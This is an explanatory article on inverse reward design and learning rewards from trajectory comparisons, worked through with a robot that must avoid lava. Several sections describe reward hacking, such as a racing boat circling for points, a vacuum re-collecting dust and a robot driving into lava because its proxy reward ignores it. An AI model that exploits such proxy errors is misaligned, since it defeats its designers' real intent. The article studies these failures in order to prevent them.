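# Inverse reward design and the spread of reward errors in learning from trajectory comparisons

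## Rewards, trajectories and human comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a board game the rules determine the reward, but for most other tasks a designer writes the reward function by hand, and a small mistake in it can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Inverse reward design uses the hand-written function as evidence about what the designer wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward function to a person's comparisons between examples of behaviour. Both methods give the agent an estimate of what the person wants, and that estimate can be wrong.

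### The decision problem

Such a task is usually formalized as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function. It also has either a fixed number of steps or a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

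A policy π gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards (discounted, if γ is below 1), and the value of a policy is the average return of the trajectories it produces.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) provides a good running example. Alice, an engineer, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass lawns, and doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava. She wants it to arrive quickly and to keep off the grass where it can.

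As an invented example, suppose Alice's wishes amount to a penalty of 1 for every dirt cell the robot crosses, 2 for every grass cell and 11 for every lava cell. A trajectory's features are then its three cell counts, φ(τ) = (dirt cells, grass cells, lava cells). The weights are w = (−1, −2, −11), and the return is the weighted sum w·φ(τ).

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows the features to be any fixed list of numbers that describes the trajectory as a whole, not just counts that build up step by step. One feature could be whether the robot left the path more than once. The best policy may then depend on the robot's history as well as its present position.

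### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The weights (−1, −2, −11) are Alice's true reward. Nobody observes the true reward directly, and Alice could not have written it down because she never thought of lava. She writes down a proxy reward instead. Suppose the proxy has the correct weights for dirt and grass, and a zero for lava because she didn't specify a weight for it. Four routes to the target, each six cells long, compare as follows.

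| Route | φ(τ) | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt path | (6, 0, 0) | −6 | −6 |
| Over a corner of the lawn | (5, 1, 0) | −7 | −7 |
| Across the lawn | (1, 5, 0) | −11 | −11 |
| Through the lava | (5, 0, 1) | −16 | −5 |

The proxy and true rewards are the same on dirt and grass, so testing on that terrain would not reveal the error in the proxy. When the map includes lava, the route through it has the highest proxy return and the lowest true return.

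Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy or learned reward while doing badly on the true one. The standard examples are a vacuum cleaner that spits out dust to collect it again, and a boat in a racing game that circles to pick up points and never finishes the race. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify the lava case separately, as a "negative side effect", because the designer left something out of the reward, but the broader definition of reward hacking covers it too.

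Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) defined this idea formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions strictly rank some two policies in opposite orders. Alice's pair is hackable because its two functions rank the dirt path and the lava route in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it ignores the kitchen but never strictly reverses the true order. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

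This test is strict and rather blunt. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training produces will be good, bad or disastrous. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The danger is that optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the agent worse off than the base policy. This describes Alice's problem well, because her proxy correlates perfectly with her wishes until the robot goes somewhere new.

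Regret is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy in use, so a robot that drives through the lava has a regret of 10. A learner that is still asking questions must run two policies in each round so that the person has two trajectories to compare. Pacchiano and colleagues define the regret of a round as the average of the two policies' regrets. A round that compares the dirt path with the route across the lawn has a regret of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. Cumulative regret is the sum over all rounds.

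### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People who cannot write down a reward can often still recognise the better of two runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

Turning the answers into a reward takes an assumption about how answers depend on returns. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If the strength of a trajectory is e raised to the power of its return, this becomes

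P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(w·φ(τ₁) − w·φ(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The logistic curve σ is the link function, which turns a difference in return into a probability. When the difference is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either trajectory. When it is 1, as between the dirt path and the corner of the lawn, the person picks the dirt path 73% of the time. When it is 5, as between the dirt path and the full lawn, the person picks the dirt path 99.3% of the time. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

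The predicted answers depend only on the difference between two routes' scores. All four of Alice's routes have six cells, so the weights (0, −1, −10) and (−1, −2, −11) predict the same answers about them. The level of the scores therefore has to be set by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, while Christiano and colleagues rescale their learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

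The fitting itself is maximum likelihood: choose the weights under which the answers that people actually gave were most probable. Write τ⁺ for the trajectory that the person chose in a comparison and τ⁻ for the other one. The quantity to maximise is the sum, over all comparisons, of

log σ(w·φ(τ⁺) − w·φ(τ⁻)).

Developers use the same formula to fit the reward models used to train chatbots, with a neural network in place of w·φ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the formula step by step for that case.

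Suppose Alice compares the dirt path with the corner of the lawn 100 times and picks the dirt path 73 times. If g is the unknown gap in return, the likelihood is σ(g)⁷³ × (1 − σ(g))²⁷. It peaks where σ(g) = 0.73, which gives g = ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, very close to the true gap of 1. The fit can recover how much Alice minds one cell of grass because she "wrongly" picked the corner 27 times.

All this depends on the model being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward affects the answer, and answers are independent of one another and of who gives them. Real data often violate these assumptions, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that it is then unclear whether fitting the model recovers the person's true preferences.

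### Why near-certain answers say little

Suppose Alice now compares the dirt path with the full lawn 100 times. The true reward gap is 5, so she picks the trajectory with the lower reward less than once on average, and about half the time she never picks it. If she never does, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Pacchiano and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a penalty on large weights and assuming a known upper limit on their size. This keeps the estimate finite, but it then depends heavily on the limit and the penalty when it should depend on the data.

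The slope of the link function, σ′, measures how much the probability of an answer changes when the gap changes slightly. A small error in the probability therefore becomes an error about 1/σ′ times as large in the inferred gap. For the logistic curve, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so 1/σ′(x) = e^x + 2 + e^−x. This factor is 4 at a gap of zero and grows exponentially as the gap widens in either direction.

| Dirt path against | Gap in return | Chance of choosing the dirt path | 1/σ′ | Chance that all 100 answers favour the dirt path |
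|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the lawn | 1 | 73% | 5 | almost nil |
| Full lawn | 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 51% |
| Lava | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 99.5% |

The curvature constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the return differences that a problem allows. For Alice's four routes, κ is about 22,000 because one route goes through lava, but most of the comparisons she might make are far more informative than the one that determines κ.

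Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain how the constant makes reward estimates less accurate. An error in the estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated preference probability multiplied by 1/σ′. If the estimated probability is off by half a percentage point, the estimated gap could fall anywhere from 0.97 to 1.03 when the true gap is 1, and anywhere from 4.4 to 6.4 when the true gap is 5. When the true gap is 10, half a percentage point is about a hundred times the chance that Alice dissents, so the estimate is worthless. In the analysis by Pacchiano and colleagues, κ multiplies the radius of the region in which the true weights probably lie.

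The likelihood leads to the same conclusion. A hundred unanimous answers are only about twice as probable when the gap is 10 as when it is 5, which is weak evidence for telling a nuisance from a catastrophe. Such pairs also affect the fit less as the fitted gap grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each answer's effect on the reward is weighted by 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.27 at a fitted gap of 1 and 0.007 at 5.

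Near-certain answers establish which of two trajectories is better, which is enough for many decisions but not for those that involve risk. Suppose the robot can drive along the rim of the lava, with a one in ten chance of slipping into a single lava cell, or take a detour of two extra dirt cells, which lowers its total reward by 2. If the reward for lava is 10 lower than for dirt, the chance of slipping lowers the expected reward by 1, so the rim is the better route. If the reward for lava is 30 lower, the chance of slipping lowers the expected reward by 3, so the detour is better. Alice's comparisons of lava with dirt would look the same in both cases.

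### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, were not the first to learn from human judgments. Lambert traces the line back to earlier systems such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions one at a time. The 2017 paper brought the idea to deep neural networks, and its loop became the pattern for much of what followed. Three processes run side by side:

1. The current policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total learned reward.
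2. The system cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person. The person picks one clip, calls the two equal, or says that they do not compare, in which case the system drops the pair.
3. The system refits the learned reward to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

The team added a correction for human error. People make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious, so the model assumes that one answer in ten is a random choice between the two clips. The predicted probability that a person picks the better clip therefore never exceeds 95%. A reward gap of 5 gives 94.4% and a gap of 10 gives 95.0%, so the two gaps are even harder to tell apart.

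With a few hundred to a few thousand answers per task, the loop nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed. Training on human feedback beat training on the true reward in the driving game Enduro, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. Each result with real human answers comes from a single run, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers also used under an hour of feedback to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task they saw no obvious way to write a reward for.

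Repeating the loop mattered because, when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, so volleys went on indefinitely. Alice's robot could fail in the same way, because comparisons collected before it first comes near lava contain no information about lava.

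Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the loop to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). A prompt replaced the starting state, a whole response replaced the trajectory, and people chose the best of four responses. Training then raises the learned reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually the language model before this training.

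For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is the average of

r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where r̂ is the learned reward, π_ref the reference policy and β a number that the designer sets. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. If training raises the probability of some response from 1% to 50%, that response pays a penalty of β × ln 50, or about 3.9β, and its learned reward has to be high enough to cover the cost.

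The penalty mainly guards against errors in the learned reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard argument that a policy that maximises this reward alone may exploit its errors. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range where the learned reward was still valid. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small β lets it move further from the data to increase its reward. According to Lambert, most systems that train language models on human feedback still used such a penalty in 2026.

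## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A KL penalty limits how far an agent can exploit an error in its reward, but it gives no information about where the error is. Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for estimating which parts of a written reward can be trusted. Alice tested her weights for dirt and grass but never her weight of zero for lava, so a robot with a record of her tests can treat the lava weight as unknown.

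Automating reward design has not removed the problem. Systems such as Eureka have a language model write and revise the reward code from a task description. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting policies reach the final goal but often fit the instructions poorly.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Satinder Singh and colleagues formalised reward design in 2010. A reward design problem has four parts:

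- the true reward r*;
- a world model M̃, which is an MDP without a reward function and stands for the environment the designer has in mind;
- a set of proxy rewards that the designer could write;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory once the agent has a particular proxy in M̃.

The designer's job is to pick a proxy that makes the agent earn a high true return in M̃. Singh's group was interested in agents with limited abilities, which can do better with a reward that differs from the designer's real measure of success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the designer as limited, making mistakes when writing the proxy.

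In the inverse problem, the robot must infer the true reward r* from the proxy that the designer chose, given the world model, the set of proxies, the agent model and a space of possible true rewards. The answer is a probability distribution, since several true rewards usually explain the choice equally well. The inference relies on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the higher the true return it leads to in the training environment.

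The assumption applies only to the training environment. If two candidate rewards give the same values to everything the robot might do there, Alice's choice of proxy is not evidence for one over the other, even when one of them is the proxy itself.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older method, infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. IRD makes the same kind of inference from a written reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. What Alice left out of her reward function is informative in the same way, but only if she had a reason to include it, and she had no reason to mention lava when her map contained none.

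### A model of the designer

Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy weights and φ̃ for the average feature counts of the robot's trajectories when it follows w̃ in M̃. The behaviour that the proxy produces is then worth w*·φ̃ to Alice. The designer model is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The number β, which has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty, expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random. As β grows, she almost always picks one of the proxies that lead to the best behaviour available. If she had only two proxies to choose from, the formula would reduce to the Bradley–Terry model, with the gap in true value multiplied by β. Writing a reward is in this sense an answer to one large comparison between the behaviours that all the possible proxies would produce.

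Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice expects a slightly imperfect robot that follows trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(τ)). This maximum-entropy model of behaviour makes good trajectories more likely than bad ones without ruling any out. The example below uses a perfect optimiser to keep the arithmetic short.

Bayes' rule turns the designer model around. The posterior probability that the true weights are w is

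P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability of w. The normalising constant Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃′) over every proxy that Alice could have written, with φ̃′ the feature counts that each one produces. For a continuous range of proxies the sum becomes an integral.

### An example with three candidate rewards

Suppose Alice's true reward and her proxy can each be one of only three sets of weights on (dirt, grass, lava). All three sets have the same prior probability, and β = 1. The training map has two routes.

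| Weights | Return of 2 dirt + 2 grass | Return of 6 dirt | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (−1, −3, 0) | −8 | −6 | 6 dirt |
| b = (−1, −3, −10) | −8 | −6 | 6 dirt |
| c = (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −6 | 2 dirt + 2 grass |

Alice writes a. If her true reward is a, writing either a or b earns her −6 and writing c earns her −8, so she writes a with probability e^−6/(2e^−6 + e^−8) ≈ 0.468. The probability is the same if her true reward is b. If it is c, writing either a or b earns her −6 and writing c earns her −4, so she writes a with probability e^−6/(2e^−6 + e^−4) ≈ 0.107. Dividing each of the three probabilities by their total gives posterior probabilities of about 0.449 for a, 0.449 for b and 0.102 for c.

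Although Alice wrote a, b is exactly as probable. Raising β to 3, which assumes she is more skilled, cuts the probability of c to about 0.2% but leaves a and b equal at just under a half each.

Adding a third training route of 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, with everything else unchanged, would separate them. A robot with proxy a would then drive through the lava in training, where Alice would see it. She would almost never have accepted that if b were her true reward, so the probability of b would fall to about 0.1%. But none of the three proxies would now send the robot over the grass, so Alice's grass penalty would no longer count as evidence, and a and c would become equally probable.

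The training map is again the original one, and the robot is now on a new map where it can either cross 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell or take a longer route over 8 dirt cells.

| | Posterior | 3 dirt + 1 lava | 8 dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.449 | −3 | −8 |
| b | 0.449 | −13 | −8 |
| c | 0.102 | −3 | −8 |
| Average return | | −7.5 | −8 |
| Worst return | | −13 | −8 |

A robot that maximises its average return crosses the lava, because crossing scores half a point more on average than the detour. It would take the detour only if b had a probability above one half, which cannot happen here because a is always as probable as b. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Both robots make the same inference, so whether Alice's robot survives depends on how it uses the result to plan.

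### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

In the example, exp(w·φ̃) equals e^−6 for all three candidates, because they agree about dirt and the observed behaviour involves only dirt. Without Z̃(w), the posterior would have stayed at one third each, so all the evidence against c comes from this constant. Dividing by it compares what Alice got with what she could have got by writing a different reward. It also stops the inference from favouring candidates just because they assign high rewards. A candidate that assigned +10 per dirt cell would have a numerator of e^60, but its constant would be correspondingly large.

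Z̃(w) depends on w, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares two candidate values of w. Computing it requires summing a term for every possible proxy, and each term requires solving a planning problem to find how the robot would behave under that proxy. With ten possible values per weight, there are 1,000 planning problems for three features and 10^50 for 50 features. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

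Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In the sampling version, the robot draws N sets of weights w₀, …, w_{N−1} at random, works out the feature counts φᵢ that each produces in training, and uses

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

The extra term at the front uses φ_w, the feature counts that the candidate w would produce. (The conference version omits β from this term, which makes no difference at β = 1; the form here fits the definition of Z̃.) The researchers included the term because it helped in practice, and the example suggests why. Suppose the random draw contains a and b but not c. Without the extra term, the robot never considers the grass route, and c looks as probable as the others. With it, the robot finds that a designer who wanted c could have done better by writing c, and the probability of c drops to 0.14, close to the exact 0.10.

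The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(τ)) dτ)^β.

This is the constant from maximum-entropy IRL. The robot works out what the proxy makes it do in training, then runs ordinary IRL as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more skilled the robot assumes Alice is, the larger β is. In the example, this gives posteriors of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. The method gives c a somewhat lower posterior than the exact version does because it considers two routes, while the exact version considers three proxies, two of which lead to the dirt route. A designer choosing among proxies ends up with the dirt route by accident more often than a demonstrator choosing between routes.

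Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same constants to the features of every training trajectory leaves both the exact posterior and the IRL version unchanged, because the shift multiplies the numerator and the normalizing constant by the same factor. Worst-case planning lacks this property, which is a problem because adding constants to the features can change the trajectory it chooses.

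### Planning for the worst case

The obvious way to use a posterior is to maximise the average return, which is the same as planning with the average weights, here about (−1, −2.8, −4.5). The robot then acts as though the weight on lava were certainly −4.5, even though the posterior shows that it has no information about lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior and look for the trajectory with the best worst case. They describe two versions. The robot can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory,

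τ* = argmax over τ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(τ),

or separately at each step,

τ* = argmax over τ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because the worst weights can change from one cell to the next. Suppose the sample contains a = (−1, −3, 0) and another set d = (−1, −1, −10), and the robot is considering a short cut over 2 grass cells and 1 lava cell. The short cut returns −6 under a and −12 under d, so its worst case as a whole is −12. Step by step, the robot charges −3 for each grass cell and −10 for the lava, a total of −16. Against a detour of 14 dirt cells, the whole-trajectory planner takes the short cut and the step-by-step planner goes round.

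The whole-trajectory version is also harder to compute, because the total no longer splits into a reward for each state. Standard methods for MDPs therefore don't apply, and the robot needs a technique such as linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more reliable at avoiding bad outcomes. The researchers suspect that this has to do with sampling. Step by step, the robot needs one sampled set of weights that gives lava a low reward and another that gives grass a low reward, whereas for a whole trajectory it needs a single set that gives every terrain a low reward, and a modest sample may not contain one. Sampling limits both versions, however. The planner cannot guard against a disaster that isn't represented in its sample, and a disaster with a posterior probability of 1% is missing from 37% of samples of size 100.

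Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every route's features can change which route the robot chooses when it maximises worst-case return, but not when it maximises average return. For the two routes on the test map, we can measure each route's return as a gain or loss against some baseline, separately under each candidate reward.

| Baseline | Worst case, 3 dirt + 1 lava | Worst case, 8 dirt | Choice |
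|---|---|---|---|
| No cells crossed | −13 | −8 | detour |
| The lava route itself | 0 | −5 | lava |
| The training route (6 dirt) | −7 | −2 | detour |
| All routes on the test map | −5.01 | −5.01 | tie |

If the lava route is the baseline, the cautious robot drives into the lava, because that route scores zero whatever the true reward is, while leaving it would lose 5 if a or c is true. The original problem doesn't specify a baseline, so the designer of the planner has to choose one.

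Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider three baselines. The first sets the starting state's reward to zero, which makes the robot stay where it is, or try to, when it is very unsure. The second uses the training features φ̃, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like its behaviour in training. The third subtracts log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) dτ, a rough measure of the reward available in the environment under wᵢ. This third baseline produces the tie in the table, because the lava route loses 5 against the alternative if b is true, and the detour loses 5 if a or c is true.

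The training baseline worked best in their tests. They put this down to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route much like those it had taken before. They expect the best baseline to vary with the situation. A robot that operates somewhere quite unlike its training environment may have no familiar behaviour to fall back on.

### The Lavaland experiments

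Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves north, south, east or west across dirt, grass and lava towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and risk-averse planning, one for each approximation of the normalising constant. They measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

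In two of the four conditions, the robot had a direct indicator of each terrain. One of these matched the worked example, where the robot had a lava indicator but lava never appeared in training. Every weight on that indicator therefore fitted the proxy equally well.

The other experiment simulated reward hacking. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as a target. Suppose the proxy rewards whatever the second sensor reports as a target. A reward that relied on the first sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so IRD assigns both rewards the same probability. Lava has a high value under one reward and a low value under the other, while a real target has a high value under both, so the worst-case planner heads for the real target.

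In the remaining conditions, the robot could not observe the terrain type directly and had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose average and spread depended on the terrain type. The designer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the "raw observations" condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 labelled examples of these three terrains. In the "classifier features" condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the designer's rewards to the labels.

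In the indicator conditions, the IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot. The raw-observation results followed essentially the same pattern, although the robot had no concept of lava. Many sets of 50 weights produce the right behaviour on familiar terrain but assign different values to a lava cell, so a worst-case planner avoids it. The researchers report these rates only in a bar chart, with a scale that runs to 40% for the indicator conditions and 80% for hidden terrain, so the results support a ranking of methods better than a precise estimate of the benefit.

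Every method did worse with classifier features. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had to give every lava cell one of its three labels. On a hypothetical map with five lava cells, each equally likely to get any of the three labels, the chance that at least one looks like a target is 87%, and a robot seeking targets will go there. The IRD robot did worse because the proxy depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. The inference had to find linear rewards that reproduced the proxy's behaviour before it could measure how much those rewards differed on lava. This first step was easy when the proxy was linear in the raw numbers.

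The design of these experiments limits what they can establish. No people took part, and in the indicator conditions the researchers drew the proxy uniformly at random, so the tests do not show whether real designers make the errors that the designer model assumes. The researchers also chose a planning method after the preliminary comparison, which used the same side-effect and reward-hacking features. The share of runs that enter lava does not penalize excessive caution, since a robot that never left its first cell would have a perfect score.

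### Separate rewards for separate environments

A designer usually has several training environments in mind, and a single reward has to work in all of them. Adjusting a weight to fix the robot's behaviour on one map often breaks it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and then treat all of them as evidence about one true reward. They assume that, given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment. The probabilities then multiply:

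P(w* = w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N).

Suppose Alice writes the reward *a* for her original training map. She then writes *b* for a second map, where the robot can cross either 3 dirt cells and 1 lava cell or 8 dirt cells. A designer who didn't mind lava would write *b* for this map about 0.3% of the time, and one who did mind would write it 98.7% of the time. Multiplying these likelihoods by the evidence from the original map raises the probability of *b* from 0.449 to 0.996. The average return of the lava route falls to about −13, so even a robot that plans with average weights now goes around the lava.

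Ratner and colleagues plan with the average weights for simplicity. They aimed to make rewards easier to write for conditions the designer has thought of, and their robot takes no extra care in conditions that nobody considered.

Two studies tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 participants used sliders to set the terrain weights for five grid maps. In the other, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm, which had to move around a table while keeping its distance from a vase and from a person's head and torso. Every participant set weights both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Averaged over the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

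Part of this gain could have come from the Bayesian inference alone, so the researchers also applied the inference to the rewards participants designed for all the maps together. In the grid study this lowered regret, which is some evidence that IRD helps with proxies written by real people. Separate design still had significantly lower regret in both studies.

In follow-up studies on the grid, the advantage of separate design was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains per map, the trade-off was trivial with either method, and with all five, designing for one map was as complicated as designing for the whole set. Separate design gave lower regret with three to nine maps, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five maps.

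Another follow-up varied how many different rewards would produce the desired route on a map. When few rewards did, participants found the map harder to design for, but the reward they chose was more informative about the true reward, and regret on new maps was lower. On these maps, separate design no longer had a significant advantage in regret.

In the studies, the researchers showed participants the ideal trajectory and asked them to find weights that reproduced it. This artificial setup matters for Alice's case because participants could misjudge a weight but had no opportunity to forget something they cared about.

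### What the method takes for granted

IRD assumes a designer who is nearly optimal in training. This is reasonable for someone who watches the robot and keeps changing the reward until the behaviour looks right. It is less reasonable when training is slow or the reward has to work on many maps. The robot also needs a value for β, which represents how good the designer is. Suppose Alice wanted c but wrote a by mistake. The posterior probability of c is then 10% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 3. If β is too high, an ordinary mistake in the written reward ends up with nearly all the posterior probability.

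The designer model also treats errors as random and independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors as future work, but multiplying evidence over several environments makes the problem worse. One observation of a on the original training map favours a over c by odds of 4.4 to 1. One observation on each of five such maps favours it by about 1,600 to 1 if the errors are independent. If Alice instead applies the same mistaken idea about grass all five times, the true odds stay close to 4.4 to 1, and the robot is far too confident because it assumes independence.

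Worst-case planning also works only if the set of candidate rewards contains the true reward or one close to it. If b is removed from the worked example, every remaining candidate gives lava a weight of zero. The worst-case return is then −3 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Whoever chooses the candidates must therefore include some that give unfamiliar features large negative weights.

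Restricting rewards to linear functions can exclude the true reward in the same way. If the robot sees terrain as red, green and blue values, there is probably no weighted sum of the three colours that ranks dirt, grass, lava and target as Alice would. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows, in a model of a robot that takes orders from a person, that the robot keeps making mistakes indefinitely if its representation of the person's preferences omits something relevant. It also gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses.

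Even when all these conditions hold, worst-case planning avoids unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good. The strange red cell could be a pot of gold worth +10 to Alice. The training map contained neither gold nor lava, so a weight of +10 is as compatible with her proxy as a weight of −10, and the robot plans for the lower one. Compared with crossing the cell, going round it leaves Alice 5 better off if it is lava and 15 worse off if it is gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect that it will be better to use the posterior to ask the designer about the cell.

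## What trajectory comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward

The robot could ask Alice about the red cell by showing her two routes, one through the cell and one around it, and recording which she prefers. It could not identify her true reward this way, even if it asked unlimited questions and the Bradley–Terry model described her answers perfectly, because some differences between rewards never affect her answers.

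Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "partial identifiability" for the case where several rewards are equally plausible given the feedback. Whether this ambiguity causes harm depends on what the robot uses the reward for.

### Written rewards, demonstrations and comparisons as choices

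Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human feedback with one formula. A person picks an option c from a set of options, and a rule ψ, which they call the grounding function, turns each option into robot behaviour. The probability of picking c is proportional to

exp(β × average true return of ψ(c)).

This is the designer model of inverse reward design with the set of options left unspecified. The three kinds of evidence relevant here fit the model as follows.

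| Evidence | What Alice chooses from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | Every proxy she could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that proxy |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have driven | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |

When β is very large, each choice implies that the chosen option is at least as good as every other option. Alice again has four six-cell routes: all dirt, over a corner of the lawn, across the lawn, and through the lava. If she demonstrates the dirt path and never errs, the robot learns that a dirt cell is at least as good as either a grass cell or a lava cell. If she instead compares the dirt path with the route over the corner of the lawn and prefers the dirt path, the robot learns only that a dirt cell is at least as good as a grass cell.

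A demonstration can therefore carry more information than a comparison, but the robot has to guess which options the demonstrator was considering. Suppose Alice never noticed a gap in a hedge, and a route through it crosses only three dirt cells. A robot that assumes she knew about the gap will infer that she had a reason to avoid it. Jeon and colleagues point out this risk for every kind of feedback with an unstated set of options. A comparison avoids the risk because the robot chose both options and showed them to her. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot pick the most informative type of feedback, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning.

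### From choice probabilities to returns

With unlimited data, the robot knows the exact probability P that Alice prefers τ₁ to τ₂. It can then run the Bradley–Terry formula backwards. Writing G(τ) for the true return of τ,

G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) = (1/β) ln(P/(1 − P)).

As *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains, this works because each value of the logistic curve corresponds to exactly one difference in return. The robot can pick one trajectory as a reference and measure every other trajectory against it. Relative to the dirt path, Alice's other three routes have returns of −1, −5 and −10, but her answers don't show that the dirt path's own return is −6. The comparisons determine the returns up to a constant, and adding the same constant to every trajectory's return doesn't change which policy is best.

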